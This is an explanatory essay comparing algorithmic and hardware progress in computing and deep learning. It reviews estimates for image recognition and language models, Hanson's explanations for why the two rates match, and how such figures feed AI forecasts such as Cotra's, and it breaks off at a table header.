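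By late 2018 deep learning seemed to suit words too, although two years earlier a natural reading was that it suited only pictures and sounds. In October 2018 Google presented BERT, a network that first learned to fill in missing words in a huge amount of ordinary text. Its developers then trained copies of it briefly on each task. On GLUE, a set of nine language tests that includes recognising paraphrases, BERT raised the best average score by 7.7 points, to 80.5. Other systems passed the estimated human score in 2019. Researchers replaced GLUE with a harder set of tests, and programs passed the human score on those in early 2021.

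There really was no break in 2016, but that was a poor guide to what would happen next. The older neural systems had to learn each task mostly from its own labelled examples, often only a few thousand. Hinton's team had over a million labelled photographs in 2012, but language tasks had nothing comparable. BERT got around this shortage by learning from unlabelled text first.

Davis's own example shows the change most directly. Choosing the most recent noun gets most pronouns right, but it fails on sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big". Changing "big" to "small" makes "it" refer to the suitcase instead of the trophy. In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test made of such pairs, the Winograd Schema Challenge, which Davis helped develop. A program that ignores the changed word can get only half the answers right. By 2019 several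 language models were scoring above 90 percent. In 2022 Davis and four colleagues published a history of the test titled *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*.

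## Do algorithms still gain about as much as hardware in deep learning?

In deep learning, algorithms have gained about three times as much as chips, well above the 50 to 100 percent of hardware gains in Grace's survey. But developers have also bought many more chips. The gain from algorithms is about two thirds as large as the growth in total computation used to train the largest models, which is within her range. Both comparisons use the best-known estimate for language models, that the computation needed for a given performance falls to about a third each year. Other estimates of algorithmic progress are much higher, and *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a range of 3 to 60 times a year.

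### Holding performance fixed

Grace hadn't separated algorithms from hardware in machine learning. Later researchers did so by choosing a level of performance and measuring how much computation it took to train a network to that level. This method resembles the tests that ran old and new solvers on one machine, but it counts arithmetic operations instead of seconds, so the speed of the machine doesn't matter.

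Suppose a network needs 1,000 units of computation to learn to label photographs with a certain accuracy, and a network designed four years later needs only 250. If the developers also use ten times as much computation as before, their effective compute has grown 40-fold, meaning they would have needed 40 times the original computation to do as well with the old network. This calculation is correct only if the fourfold saving also holds for much larger networks.

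Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI made an early measurement of this kind in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. Their baseline was AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest. Their trained copy had the right label among its five guesses for 79.1 percent of the photographs. They counted the operations that later networks needed in training to match this score. Successive networks reduced the number by factors of 4.3, 11, 21, 25 and, in 2019, 44. The 2019 network, EfficientNet, needed 22 times fewer passes through the photographs than AlexNet and half as many operations per pass.

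The computation needed fell 44-fold in seven years, which means it halved every 16 months. Chips that double in speed every two years would have become 11 times as fast in that time. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms therefore gained about one and a half times as much as hardware.

The measured saving depends on the details of training and on the task. AlexNet came within a fraction of a percentage point of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and stopping there would have cut the saving from 44-fold to 30-fold. For translation, Hernandez and Brown found a 61-fold saving in three years, which means the compute needed halved every six months.

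The choice of target matters even more, as it did in the comparison of chess engines from 1995 and 2015. Algorithms look unimportant when the target is easy and decisive when it is hard. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) calculated that the choice of target could change the measured pace of progress about tenfold.

They therefore used published results at many levels of accuracy, and fitted a formula in which accuracy depends on computation, the number of training pictures and the year. If later networks do better with the same computation and number of pictures, the difference counts as algorithmic progress. They estimated that the computation needed to reach a given accuracy halved every nine months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4 to 25 months.

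Erdil and Besiroglu also divided the gains in accuracy among their causes. The shares depend on which cause one counts first, as with the time saved on Grötschel's planning problem, so they averaged over every order. Between AlexNet and the much larger network ViT-H/14, algorithms and computation each accounted for about 44 percent of the improvement, and additional training images for the other 12 percent.

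### Language models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, applied a similar method to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They measured how well each model predicted the next word, or piece of a word, in standard collections of text. Their formula for the prediction error is, in simplified form,

error = *A* / (*N* × e^(*gt*))^*α* + *B* / (*D* × e^(*ht*))^*β*.

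Here *N* is the number of adjustable values in the network, *D* is the amount of training text and *t* is the time in years. The other letters are constants estimated from the data. If *g* is positive, a network of a given size performs as well each year as a larger one did the year before, and if *h* is positive, a given amount of text is as useful as a larger amount was the year before. Training computation is roughly proportional to *N* × *D*, so effective compute grows at the rate *g* + *h* and doubles every ln 2 / (*g* + *h*) years.

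They estimated a doubling time of 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a gain of about 2.7 times a year, which later writers usually round to three. The separate values of *g* and *h* are much less certain than their sum.

One of their charts compares this result with older domains, including SAT solving and linear and mixed integer programming. In many of these domains, algorithms had effectively doubled the available computation every one to two years. Language models, image recognition and programs that learn by trial and error were among the fastest to improve. These tasks aren't a fair sample of deep learning, because researchers measured the ones that had attracted the most money and attention. Hernandez and Brown acknowledged that all the tasks they studied had received large investments and shown obvious progress. Grace had worried about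 the same selection effect.

Extending the trend over 2014 to 2023 gives a 22,000-fold gain from algorithms, while the computation used for training grew about a millionfold. Measured in orders of magnitude, the gain from algorithms is 72 percent as large (4.3 against six). But Ho and colleagues warned that they hadn't observed a saving anywhere near this large. Few early researchers trained networks with enough computation for anyone to observe one, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) later found that most of the gains appear only at large scale.

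The formula also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time, which is false. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review by the research group behind several of these estimates, describes Parker Whitfill's argument that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. Whitfill also worked on a 2025 study that estimated threefold progress a year, with an interval from twofold to 40-fold.

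### Higher estimates in late 2025

Most tests of language models become too easy within a year or two, so it is hard to follow progress on any one of them for long. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4, from March 2023, scores 1.60 on it, and GPT-5, from 2025, scores 2.65. They then assumed that

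capability = *k* × ln(training computation) + *b*,

where *k* is the benefit of extra computation and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. The calculation has three steps:

1. Estimate *k* from models of different sizes that a developer trained with the same methods and data. Three families of Meta's Llama models gave an average of 0.168.
2. Use this *k* to work out *b* for the most capable models over time. It rose by 0.297 a year.
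3. Convert the rise into computation. A year of better algorithms is worth as much as multiplying computation by e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

The weak point is *k*, which is based on only twelve models. The estimated rate of progress is fivefold a year using the original Llama family, fourfold using Llama 2 and twentyfold using Llama 3.1. Allowing for statistical error as well, Ho and colleagues put the range at 1- to 50-fold a year.

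Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (MIRI, 2025) reports still higher figures, for models released between 2023 and 2025. Scher took a series of scores on an index that averages ten tests. For each score, he fitted a line to the models that had reached it with less training computation than any earlier model, to estimate how fast the computation needed had fallen. The median estimate was 16-fold a year, and an average that gave more weight to the scores he trusted most was 57-fold.

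The slopes ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold a year, so neither summary is very reliable. The steepest line, for a score of 45, begins with xAI's Grok 3. About a week later Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which by outside estimates reached the same score with far less computation, but algorithms had not improved that much in a week. After a critic blamed Grok 3 and one of the Llama models for the high result, Scher reran the analysis without them. The weighted average fell to 44-fold, but the median was still 16-fold. His overall guess was 20-fold, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200.

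### Why the estimates differ so much

Scher measured what he calls catch-up progress, or how quickly developers reduce the computation needed to match an existing level of performance. This can be faster than the rate at which better algorithms improve the best models, because developers know the goal is possible and can train a small model on the output of a larger one, a technique called distillation. Ho and colleagues tried to leave distilled models out of their main estimate, while Scher included them.

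The estimates also cover different stages of training. The threefold figure from 2024 covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Scher's scores also reflect post-training, in which developers teach the model to follow instructions or reason through problems in steps. A model that reasons in steps can do well after less training, but it uses more computation for each answer.

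The effect was large for two models from Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and scored higher with about one eleventh of the training computation. But it wrote about seven times as much text to complete the tests in the index, and Scher estimated that running them cost about $38, compared with $3.40 for the older model. Counting only training computation therefore makes the newer model look far more efficient than it is for someone paying to use it.

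A single dataset can produce most of the range of estimates. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They separated progress shared by the whole field from the advantages of particular developers and models. Shared progress cut the computation needed for a given score 7.5-fold between their first and last periods, about 20 months apart. This is about 3.5-fold a year, close to the estimate from 2024.

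They also looked for the smallest model that reached a modest score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Among ten major developers, the computation it needed fell 50-fold over roughly two years, or about 7-fold a year. When they included small developers, it fell nearly 8,000-fold, or about 90-fold a year. The smallest successful model reflects shared progress, but also an unusually efficient developer and often luck or specialisation, so this measure improves much faster than the field as a whole.

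Several other sources are close to the lower figure. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists the halving time of about eight months alongside Anthropic head Dario Amodei's guess of about fourfold a year and an estimate of threefold a year based on the prices of using open models. The price study adjusted for cheaper hardware, but it measured the cost of running models, not training them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) finds that the rates for training and running models agree after such an adjustment.

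Epoch AI's best guess is that algorithmic progress is tenfold a year once post-training is included, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. Threefold a year is therefore a reasonable figure for pre-training up to 2023, but probably too low for training as a whole since then.

### Two meanings of hardware progress

Whether any of these rates fits Grace's range depends on how hardware progress is measured. The term can mean more computation per chip or per dollar, or growth in the total computation behind the largest projects, which also reflects higher spending. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) reports that computation per dollar has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year for six decades, while the computation in the largest training runs has grown by a factor of about four a year over the past decade. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the growth in the largest training runs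 at a factor of about five a year.

Take an algorithmic gain of threefold a year and compare it with chips that double in speed every two years, or grow by a factor of 1.41 a year:

ln 3 / ln 1.41 = 3.2.

Algorithms gained a little over three times as much as hardware. Now compare the same gain with training computation that grows fivefold a year:

ln 3 / ln 5 = 0.68.

By this measure algorithms gained 68 percent as much. The table repeats the calculation for the higher estimates.

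| Estimate | Gain per year | Relative to faster chips | Relative to all training computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | 320% | 68% |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6-fold | 520% | 111% |
| MIRI, median | 16-fold | 800% | 172% |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60-fold | 1,180% | 254% |

In the early surveys, hardware progress mostly meant faster chips. For chess, Grace assumed that processor speed doubled at a regular rate, and the later solver experiments compared one old computer with one new one. Grace's factoring data were an exception because they included the use of more machines. The third column is still the closest match to her headline finding, and every estimate in it is far above 100 percent.

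Most of the growth in training computation comes from spending. If computation per dollar grows 1.5-fold a year and training computation grows fivefold, spending accounts for the remaining factor of 3.3, or three quarters of the growth on a logarithmic scale. The 68 percent figure therefore depends as much on investment as on algorithms. If budgets stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, it would rise to about 270 percent.

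The gap between the two comparisons was even wider in the 2010s. Hernandez and Brown combined a 300,000-fold increase in the computation used in the largest training runs between 2012 and 2018 with a 25-fold gain from algorithms, for a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute. Chips that doubled in speed every two years would have contributed only about an eightfold increase in six years. The rest came from spending more money and running more processors at once. On a logarithmic scale, the gain from algorithms was about 155 percent of the gain from faster chips but only 26 percent of the growth in computation.

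Mertens and colleagues found a similarly small share at the top of their rankings. GPT-4.5, the best model in their last period, used nearly 5,000 times as much training computation as the best model in their first, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. On a logarithmic scale, the 7.5-fold shared gain is 24 percent as large as that increase. This probably understates the usual share, because it compares only two models, whose training computation differs by much more than the general trend would predict.

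### Better algorithms or better data?

All the estimates for language models may include gains that didn't come from algorithms. Researchers measure algorithmic progress as the improvement that extra computation doesn't explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to the way economists measure technological progress, as the growth that extra labour and capital don't explain. The remainder includes the effects of everything missing from the formula, and better training data is the most obvious candidate.

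Ho and colleagues said in 2024 that their method couldn't distinguish better data from better use of the same data. Epoch AI now thinks most of the gain may come from data, and prefers the term "software progress". Developers used to train models on largely unfiltered web pages, but now they filter the text heavily, write or generate examples for the tasks they care about, and spend billions on data. A company that pays experts to write good examples may need less computation without finding a better algorithm.

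Distillation further complicates the accounting. DistilBERT, a small language model, kept 97 percent of the performance of the larger BERT with about 3 percent of the training computation. But DistilBERT learned from BERT, so training both took slightly more computation than training BERT alone. Each further small model that learns from BERT takes little computation, which is why distillation matters for catching up, but distillation doesn't reduce the computation needed to reach a level of performance for the first time.

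Whether better data counts as algorithmic progress is partly a matter of definition. If the question is how much computation a developer needs, it makes no difference whether the saving came from a better network design or cleaner text. Some studies tried to exclude distilled models and still found fast progress, though developers often don't disclose which models they distilled. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better data selection produced a total gain of at most threefold from 2012 to 2023, but they call this figure highly uncertain, and it doesn't cover the later growth of generated data.

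The evidence from image recognition is firmer. AlexNet and its successors were trained on the same ImageNet dataset, so better data can't explain the 44-fold saving. Even without better data, algorithms gained about one and a half times as much as chips. Nobody has a measurement this clean for language models over a comparable period.

Developers can also raise test scores without making a model better at other work, by training it on similar questions or letting the questions leak into its training text. This helps newer models more, because developers couldn't prepare older models for tests that didn't exist yet. The index Scher used gives a lot of weight to recent tests that require models to use software tools, and few developers trained for such tasks two years earlier. Mertens and colleagues found an 11-fold shared gain in mathematics, compared with 7.5-fold on the broader test, and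 suggested that some developers had targeted mathematics.

Epoch AI concedes that this inflates the estimates but doubts the effect is large, because models that score higher also tend to do better on other tasks. The problem is smaller still for the 2024 estimate. A year of progress lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by about 10 percent, and Ho and colleagues thought this drop was too large to be explained by changes in how people ran the tests. The bias ran the other way for AlexNet, because its developers had tuned it for the accuracy it reached, while later developers had tuned their networks for much higher accuracy. A 2019 network designed for AlexNet's score might have needed even less computation.

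## Why would algorithms improve about as fast as hardware?

The best-supported explanation is that bigger computers make better algorithms easier to find and more worth using. But the two rates match only roughly, and part of the match probably comes from how people chose and measured the examples.

In June 2013 the economist Robin Hanson, who had seen a draft of Grace's survey, wrote that the similar rates of improvement in hardware and algorithms needed explaining. Huge companies make computer chips, with economies of scale, close coordination and research departments, while algorithms seemed to come mostly from small artisans who watch and copy one another. Hardware had become about a million times cheaper in four decades, and Hanson could think of hardly anything else that had improved so fast, yet the rate for algorithms seemed to have stayed well within a factor of two of the rate for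 hardware.

### Hanson's candidate causes

Hanson suggested four things that the two industries might have in common:

- Both are digital, and formal reasoning may help people improve digital technology unusually fast. He objected that many digital technologies don't improve nearly as quickly.
- Both chip designers and algorithm researchers use software in their work, so better software tools might speed up both. Descriptions of the two fields gave such tools little weight, though.
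- Algorithms may drive hardware, if each generation of chips depends on new algorithms. Chip makers do use software to lay out circuits and look for faults, but this wasn't the story Hanson had heard.
- Hardware may drive algorithms. There may always be plenty of decent ideas that researchers can't explore until computers are fast enough.

He preferred the last explanation, and on 5 June he added another way it could work. People may already know a better algorithm but not use it because its overhead is too high for a small machine.

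For example, suppose an old algorithm takes *n*² steps on a problem of size *n*, and a new one takes 10,000*n*. On a problem of size 1,000, the old algorithm needs a million steps and the new one ten million, so nobody uses the new one. At size 10,000, both need the same number of steps. At size one million, the new algorithm needs a hundredth as many steps as the old one.

Now suppose people always solve the largest problem their computer can handle. With *C* steps available, the new algorithm can solve a problem of size *C*/10,000. The old algorithm would need the square of that number, so the speedup is

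(*C*/10,000)² / *C* = *C* / 100,000,000.

Once the new algorithm is worth using, every doubling of hardware speed also doubles the measured gain from the algorithm, even if nobody invents anything more, so algorithms improve exactly as fast as hardware. But this match depends on the exponent, so overhead can explain why the two improve together but not why they should improve at the same rate. If the old algorithm took *n*³ steps, algorithms would improve twice as fast as hardware, and if it took *n*^1.5 steps, they would improve half as fast.

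Hanson's two mechanisms can be told apart by running modern algorithms on old computers. A modern algorithm would work well on an old machine if researchers had only lacked the computing power to find it, but would be little use there if the obstacle was overhead. Chess shows some of both, since modern software could have won the 1995 championship with a fiftieth of the computation but saves far more at today's level of play. In the SAT experiment with the 1999 computer, one of the best modern solvers barely beat a 1996 solver on the old machine but far outperformed it on the new one, as expected if overhead was the obstacle.

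### After single processors slowed down

In a serial algorithm, each step needs the result of the one before, while a parallel algorithm can split its work among many processors. Hanson pointed out that progress in serial hardware had recently slowed, but progress in parallel hardware had not. He reasoned that if better hardware drives better algorithms, progress in serial algorithms should slow too, while parallel algorithms should keep improving at the same rate until progress in parallel hardware also slows.

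The slowdown in serial hardware had been visible for some time. According to the National Academies' *Today's Supercomputing Technology*, the arithmetic speed of ordinary microprocessors rose by 59 percent a year from 1988 to 2004, doubling every 18 months. Some of this came from faster circuits, and the rest from splitting each instruction into more stages and running several instructions at once. Designers had nearly exhausted both of these techniques, so the National Academies expected single processors to improve more slowly and manufacturers to compensate by putting several on each chip.

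Koch and colleagues' solver tests fit that forecast. Their old single-core code ran about 20 times faster on a modern computer than on a Pentium III from about 2000. Four years of 59 percent annual improvement would account for a factor of 6.4, leaving only about a threefold gain for the following sixteen years. This somewhat exaggerates the slowdown, because solvers also spend time fetching data from memory, and that delay had been shrinking by only about 5.5 percent a year.

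CPLEX's algorithms for mixed integer programming improved much more slowly after 2002 than in the five years before, as Hanson predicted. This is weak evidence for his explanation because diminishing returns would cause the same slowdown.

Stockfish, however, gained more from software each year between 2013 and 2021 than chess engines had in the period Grace studied. Chess isn't a purely serial task, but SAT solvers that run on one core also kept improving, possibly because developers can test a serial program in parallel. The project that used language models to rewrite SAT solvers, for instance, had 800 processor nodes for testing each version. If researchers need computing power mainly for experiments, slower growth in single-processor speed needn't hold them back.

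Factoring records stalled in the 2010s mainly because people stopped adding much computation, so the stall isn't evidence against Hanson's explanation. The most time-consuming part of factoring is easy to run in parallel, and software for the closely related discrete logarithm problem kept improving at roughly the pace of Moore's law.

He also concluded that if algorithms follow hardware, governments should subsidise hardware research, because the gains in algorithms will come anyway, "if just a bit later". Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* makes a similar argument about the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. If nobody had discovered it yet, even a badly built version would now beat its predecessor so easily that researchers could hardly miss it.

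Graphics processors are a counterexample to "just a bit later". Deep learning researchers were using them in 2012, but as far as Koch and colleagues knew, no leading mixed integer solver used them in 2020, and the general factoring record didn't benefit from them until 2026. The chips were available for years before anyone adapted these algorithms to them, so funding that work earlier might well have helped.

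### Regressions on computing power

Thompson and colleagues measured how closely performance follows computing power in five fields. They counted the computing power that programs or organisations had available, so their figures include larger purchases as well as faster chips. For each field they fitted a line of the form

performance = *a* + *b* × log₁₀(computing power)

and calculated how much of the variation in performance it explained. The last column below comes from a separate calculation, which shows how well the calendar year alone predicts the logarithm of computing power.

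| Field | Data points | Gain from ten times the computing power | Variation in performance explained | Variation in computing power explained by the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 242 Elo points | 88% | 88% |
| Go | 104 | 246 Elo points | 49% | 74% |
| Weather, 3 to 7 days ahead | 18–22 | Error smaller by 0.30–0.36°F | 73–94% | 98% |
| Oil exploration by BP | 33 | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% | 94% |
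| Protein folding | 5 | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% | 16% |

These shares don't show how much of the progress computing power caused. Suppose hardware and algorithms each produced half the progress in chess, and both improved at a steady rate. In the regression, computing power would account for all of it, because algorithms improved in step with hardware. In weather forecasting, the year predicts computing power almost perfectly, so anything else that improved steadily, such as satellite observations, would fit the fall in forecast errors nearly as well.

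The chess regression compares different programs from different years, so some of the gain it attributes to computing power probably came from better software. The estimated gain is 242 points for ten times the computing power, or 73 per doubling, whereas Grace estimated 30 to 60 per doubling by comparing versions of one program on different numbers of processors. The regression also measures computing power in positions examined per second, which depends on the program as well as the machine.

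For oil, Thompson and colleagues tried to control for time, since drilling gets harder as companies use up the easy sites. They estimate that the success rate would fall by 14 percentage points a year if computing power stayed the same. BP's computing power grew 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020. Taken literally, the estimates imply that computing added about 228 percentage points to the success rate and harder drilling took away 294, although the rate must be between 0 and 100. A regression that can't separate two trends typically produces large effects that nearly cancel.

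Time is less of a problem for protein folding, but there are only five data points. They come from a review of about 200 papers, almost none of which reported how much computation they used.

Thompson and colleagues support their causal claim with evidence from outside the regressions. They point out that the US weather service can let a one-hour calculation run for two hours and see whether the forecast improves, and that organisations have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on machines for such calculations. This is good evidence that computing power helps, but not that it accounts for 94 percent of the progress. They also say that computing power's contribution implicitly includes the algorithm changes needed to use it, which is close to Hanson's view.

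Sometimes a better algorithm also makes it worth using more hardware. In 2008, for example, the creators of the Go program MoGo ran their version of Monte Carlo tree search on supercomputers.

### Language models large and small

Researchers can separate the effects of scale and time by training old and new designs with the same amounts of computation. Gundlach and colleagues did this for language models, hoping to find the sources of the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023.

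Gundlach and colleagues started with a small modern network, replaced its parts with older versions one at a time, and measured how much more computation it needed to predict text equally well. Most parts made little difference. A newer way of encoding word order cut the computation needed by a factor of 1.44, newer training schedules cut it by less than 5 percent, and no single change tested this way cut it by as much as a factor of two. Replacing four parts together raised the computation needed by a factor of only 1.33, although multiplying the separate effects gives 3.43. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might do worse than it did in a Model T.

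At this small scale, all the improvements combined gave about an eightfold gain over the LSTM, an older design that reads text in order and carries a memory forward. Including published estimates for better data and other changes they hadn't tested raised the total to 76-fold, still about 290 times too small.

Most of the missing gain appeared when the researchers varied the amount of computation. They trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes. Transformers, which compare all the words in a passage with one another, improved faster with more computation, so their advantage grew. Forethought, using an earlier version of the results, estimates the advantage at about sixfold with 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations and 28-fold with 10¹⁷. The revised estimate is 352-fold for the amount of computation used in large training runs in 2023.

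The other large scale-dependent gain came from a better rule for dividing computation between a bigger network and more training text. Researchers had been making networks too big for the amount of training text, which wasted more computation as computing budgets grew. By 2023 the better rule reduced the computation needed by a factor of 3.7. Improvements that didn't depend on scale contributed only a factor of 2.6.

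Together these changes give about a 3,360-fold gain, and the two scale-dependent ones account for 88 percent of it on a logarithmic scale. The total is sensitive to the details of the calculation, and the paper's conference abstract still gives 6,930-fold. The table compares the estimates with chips that double in speed every two years, which makes them 32 times as fast after a decade.

| Estimate | Training computation | Algorithmic gain | Relative to faster chips |
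|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small models | 10¹⁶ operations | 20-fold | 86% |
| Gundlach and colleagues, large models | 1.3 × 10²² operations | 3,360-fold | 234% |
| Ho and colleagues | Growing over the period | 22,000-fold | 289% |

For small models, the gain from algorithms falls within Grace's range of 50 to 100 percent of the gain from chips. For large models, the same discoveries produced more than twice the gain from chips.

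The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers built as mixtures of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each word. The efficiency of these models grows by 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs, but shows no growth relative to ordinary transformers, staying at a constant factor of two. The steady growth relative to LSTMs therefore reflects larger computing budgets and one old invention, the transformer.

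### How firm is the result?

The largest figures are extrapolations, because the LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ operations, about five orders of magnitude below the 2023 level. Researchers also know much less about training large LSTMs well than about training transformers, and better settings might narrow the gap. Anson Ho, who led the 2024 estimate, accepted the main point about scale in a review for Epoch AI but called the extrapolation heroic.

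His own team, Ho and colleagues, had looked for this effect by trying versions of their formula in which the benefit of scaling up could change from year to year, and estimated that it hardly did. This estimate carries less weight than the experiments because the largest models in their data were also the newest, which makes the effects of size and date easy to confuse. They also modeled the change in benefit as gradual, whereas the switch from LSTMs to transformers was a single large step.

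Although algorithmic gains depend on scale, algorithms also improved at a fixed scale. Using the earlier version of the results, Forethought estimates that algorithms improved 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 with the actual growth in training computation, but only 155-fold with computation held at 10¹⁸ operations. The doubling time rises from about 7 months to about 13, which is still faster than Moore's law. But most of the 155-fold gain comes from the transformer. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* likewise attributes perhaps another tenfold gain to changes in the core learning algorithm since 2018.

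Scale may matter even more than the experiments suggest. Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant twofold gain from mixtures of experts, but Forethought cites two studies in which the gain grows with computation. One estimates a sevenfold gain at 10²² operations, and the other a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰. Other improvements may help less as computation grows. For example, filtering the training text helps small models, but one paper claims that with enough computation it is best not to filter.

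These findings fit Hanson's point about overhead, though the transformer was a new invention rather than an old method that only became useful on larger machines. His idea that hardware limits what researchers can explore also has some support. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a literature review, with some small tests, that found the largest advances had needed a lot of computation to develop and validate. A researcher with a small computer might try such an idea, see little benefit and abandon it.

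*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* accepts that past progress favoured large models but explains it differently. Researchers expected computing budgets to grow, so they looked for algorithms that would work well on large machines and had little incentive to improve performance on small ones. If budgets stopped growing, they might turn to methods that make better use of a fixed amount of computation. Hanson's explanation predicts that algorithmic progress would slow down along with hardware, while under this one it could continue in a different direction. Nobody can test these explanations on the largest models yet, because their training computation is still growing.

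### Is there a match to explain?

Hanson's puzzle depends on the two rates being close, but "within a factor of two" is a weak condition for growth rates. If hardware has become 1,000 times faster, algorithms meet that condition if they have improved by anything from a factor of 32 (half the hardware rate) to a factor of a million (twice the hardware rate).

But many fields fall outside that band. Gains from algorithms were as little as 15 percent of gains from hardware in SAT solving, by Grace's lowest estimate, but about 230 percent in simulations of magnets and up to about 290 percent in language models. In Sherry and Thompson's sample from textbooks, just under half of the algorithm families hardly improved.

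Selection would favor examples with moderate rates of progress. Grace looked for measurable progress, which excluded fields that stood still, and researchers soon stop using tests that every program passes. On the remaining problems, programs have improved steadily for decades without reaching a solution, and their rates of progress will often be of the same order as hardware's.

All these fields had access to much the same chips, so faster hardware alone can't explain why their algorithms improved at such different rates. It could help explain the differences if the benefits of better algorithms depend more strongly on scale in some fields than in others, as with *n*³ and *n*^1.5 in the example above. Hardware would then drive much of the progress in algorithms, but there would be no reason to expect algorithms and hardware to improve at the same rate.

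## How were the surveys used to forecast AI, and were the forecasts right?

In a prominent 2020 forecast that drew on Grace's figures, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, greatly underestimated algorithmic progress. She assumed a rate equivalent to a fourfold improvement over five years, while the best-known estimate for language models is equivalent to about 140-fold over the same period. The old records are also relevant to two unresolved disputes: whether AI will advance suddenly or gradually, and whether AI that does AI research will keep accelerating.

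### Returns on reinvestment

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asked how large the return is when a system uses its intelligence to become more intelligent.

He illustrated the question with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in 1942. The reactor's behavior depended on *k*, the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. While *k* was below 1, pulling a control rod out a little made the neutron level rise and then stabilize. At *k* = 1.0006, the level kept rising, doubling every two minutes. It rose that slowly only because 0.6 percent of the neutrons arrive late. If the other neutrons alone had brought *k* to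 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

Yudkowsky described three possibilities for AI:

- With *k* below 1, self-improvement fizzles out, because each gain is too small to pay for the next.
- With *k* slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up economic growth. The world economy already works roughly like this, since people reinvest what they produce. Yudkowsky attributed this view, tentatively, to Robin Hanson.
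- With *k* well above 1, the first system that can improve itself pulls far ahead in a short time.

The argument for a fizzle is that many problems need exponentially more computation for each further step in performance. Suppose ability grows with the natural logarithm of the work done. An AI that does 1,000 units of work gains ln 1,000, or 6.908. If it adds that gain to its work, it gets ln 1,006.908, or 6.915. The next round gives 6.915 again, so progress has practically stopped.

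Yudkowsky countered that evolution didn't need exponentially more time for each large step from earlier hominids to modern humans. People also made all their discoveries without being able to enlarge or speed up their own brains, whereas an AI could use its gains to improve its hardware and algorithms.

### What smooth curves can show

Smooth curves like Grace's are evidence for a gradual rise in AI capability. If algorithms improve through many small steps, no single insight is likely to put one group years ahead, and a system able to take over AI research should come after others that could almost do so.

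Such a survey tends to miss sudden progress because of how fields get into it. Grace needed a measure that people had kept using for years while scores rose. If a problem defeated every program for thirty years and then someone solved it in a month, its record would be a row of failures followed by a perfect score, and nobody would test it again. That record would make a poor chart of yearly progress, so the survey would probably leave it out. Long, steady records can show that gradual progress is common in the fields that have them, but not how often other fields improve suddenly.

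This doesn't show that jumps are common either. Finding out would require choosing problems before their outcomes were known and following all of them, including those that saw no progress. Sherry and Thompson's textbook sample comes closer to that than Grace's, and they did find large, infrequent improvements in it, though their measure leaves out most small ones. Even in the fields Grace studied, a long record contained no sign that AlphaGo was coming.

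Even a perfect sample would leave a second difficulty, which is that people did the research in all these records. A better SAT solver or chess engine didn't do the research for the next one. Yudkowsky made a similar point about the reactor. Fermi knew how neutrons and uranium behave, so he could tell in advance when the neutron count would keep rising instead of levelling off. Someone who had only the graph of earlier counts would have expected it to level off again.

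Yudkowsky said he didn't intend the reactor as an argument by analogy, and AI may have no such threshold. But the example shows why smooth progress by human researchers isn't enough to predict what will happen when software does the research. That prediction also requires knowing how much software improves for a given increase in research, and the old records contain some evidence on that.

### Cotra's halving time

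Cotra wanted to estimate when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her method had three main steps:

1. Estimate how much computation it would take to train such an AI with the algorithms of 2020, using the human brain as one guide.
2. Estimate how fast better algorithms will reduce that amount.
3. Find the year in which falling hardware prices and rising budgets make the remaining amount affordable.

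For the second step, she started from the 16-month halving time that Hernandez and Brown had measured for image recognition and from Paul Christiano's summary of Grace's survey. She lengthened these estimates to about two and a half years because they came from narrow problems with clear scores, which many people could work on directly. Nobody had trained a transformative AI, so researchers could not tune algorithms for that task, and any efficiency gains would have to carry over from other work. She also thought that halving the computation needed might require progress on several partly separate problems, such as vision, language and movement.

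Her rate gives a fourfold gain between 2020 and 2025 (2^(5/2.5)). The table extends other rates over five years for comparison, although none of the studies covers exactly that period.

| Source of the rate | Computation needed halves every | Gain over five years |
|---|---|---|
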